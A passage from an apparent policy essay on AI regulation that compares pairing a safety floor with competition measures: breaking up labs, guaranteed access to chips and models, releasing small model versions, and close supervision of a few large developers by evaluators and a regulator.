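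The developer of that open-weight model is Chinese, though, so the rule might mainly help companies outside American law. Amazon's best open-weight model was 177 days behind, so it would still trail by almost three months. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. If so, Chinese companies would catch up by less than 90 days.

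Amodei's claim is therefore plausible for a limit on pace but weak for exemptions. Even a limit on pace wouldn't give challengers more chips, and he names computing power as the reason AI concentrates power. A challenger that caught up would also make the race closer, and in several of the race models close rivals take fewer precautions. The full safety floor would therefore have to apply to the challenger before it caught up.

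### Combining a floor with competition policy

Governments that want both safety and less concentration can pair a safety floor with breaking up large companies, guaranteeing access to chips and cloud services, or closely overseeing a few large companies.

A break-up works best if the successors can share safety costs. If $30 million of the $50 million in the earlier example pays for test design and other work that three companies can do once, a joint testing centre would lower their total from $150 million to $90 million. The former colleagues could also use the centre to coordinate prices, so an authority would have to supervise it. A break-up makes the most sense if one company has a decisive lead, because it immediately ends that company's sole access to the best models. Its main weakness is that it also divides the company's chips and research budget, so the successors have good reasons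 to merge again even if compliance is free.

Guaranteed access to leading models and computing power would help challengers without breaking up any company. Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating the makers of leading models somewhat like public utilities, with reasonable prices and equal access. A government could apply the same principle to companies that rent out computing power, so that a cloud company couldn't favour its own AI laboratory or one it had invested in. If the start-up spent $400 million of its $500 million on computing each year, a 12.5% price cut would save it $50 million, as much as the higher compliance bill.

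Access to computing power could also help enforce the safety floor. A cloud company could rent very large clusters only to developers that have shown they meet the safety requirements. A public body should do the checking, because otherwise a cloud company that develops its own models would decide which of its rivals could train theirs. More challengers with more chips would still race on speed unless the floor limited that too. Chips are also scarce, so giving them to challengers may mean taking them from leaders, who will fight any rule that does so.

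Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring large laboratories to release small versions of their biggest models, so that outsiders could study how the models work and develop safety methods. The cost would fall on the companies best able to pay it. Outside researchers would gain the most, since small models are useful for study but poor substitutes for frontier models. Attackers might also use the small versions to find weaknesses in the originals, so developers would have to test the small versions before releasing them.

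The remaining option is to tolerate a few large companies and watch them closely. Amodei's November proposals amount to something like this, although he doesn't call it that. They combine the waiting period with mandatory tests, powers to block a model, and evaluators inside each company. This supervision is expensive. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, about 0.25% of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of each successor in the break-up example. A smaller company would presumably need fewer evaluators, but a government that relies on this kind of oversight will find it hard to also have many developers.

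It also needs a regulator that the companies can't control. Many executives have praised the proposed body modelled on FINRA, but Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, under the supervision of a government agency. They cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which found little evidence that even FINRA polices brokers adequately. Zvi doubts that evaluators are getting the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also thinks a company could meet a requirement for risk reports without revealing much.

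Others reject any arrangement that lets the leading companies continue. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

Close oversight creates a danger because whoever controls the agency has power over every leading model. A president who wanted to misuse AI would need to pressure only three companies. Anthropic's draft bill limits this danger by requiring the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge before it can block a model. But this requirement can't stop a government from quietly demanding special access to a model. To prevent this, the law would have to require evaluators to report such demands to Congress or a court, and protect them from being fired for doing so.
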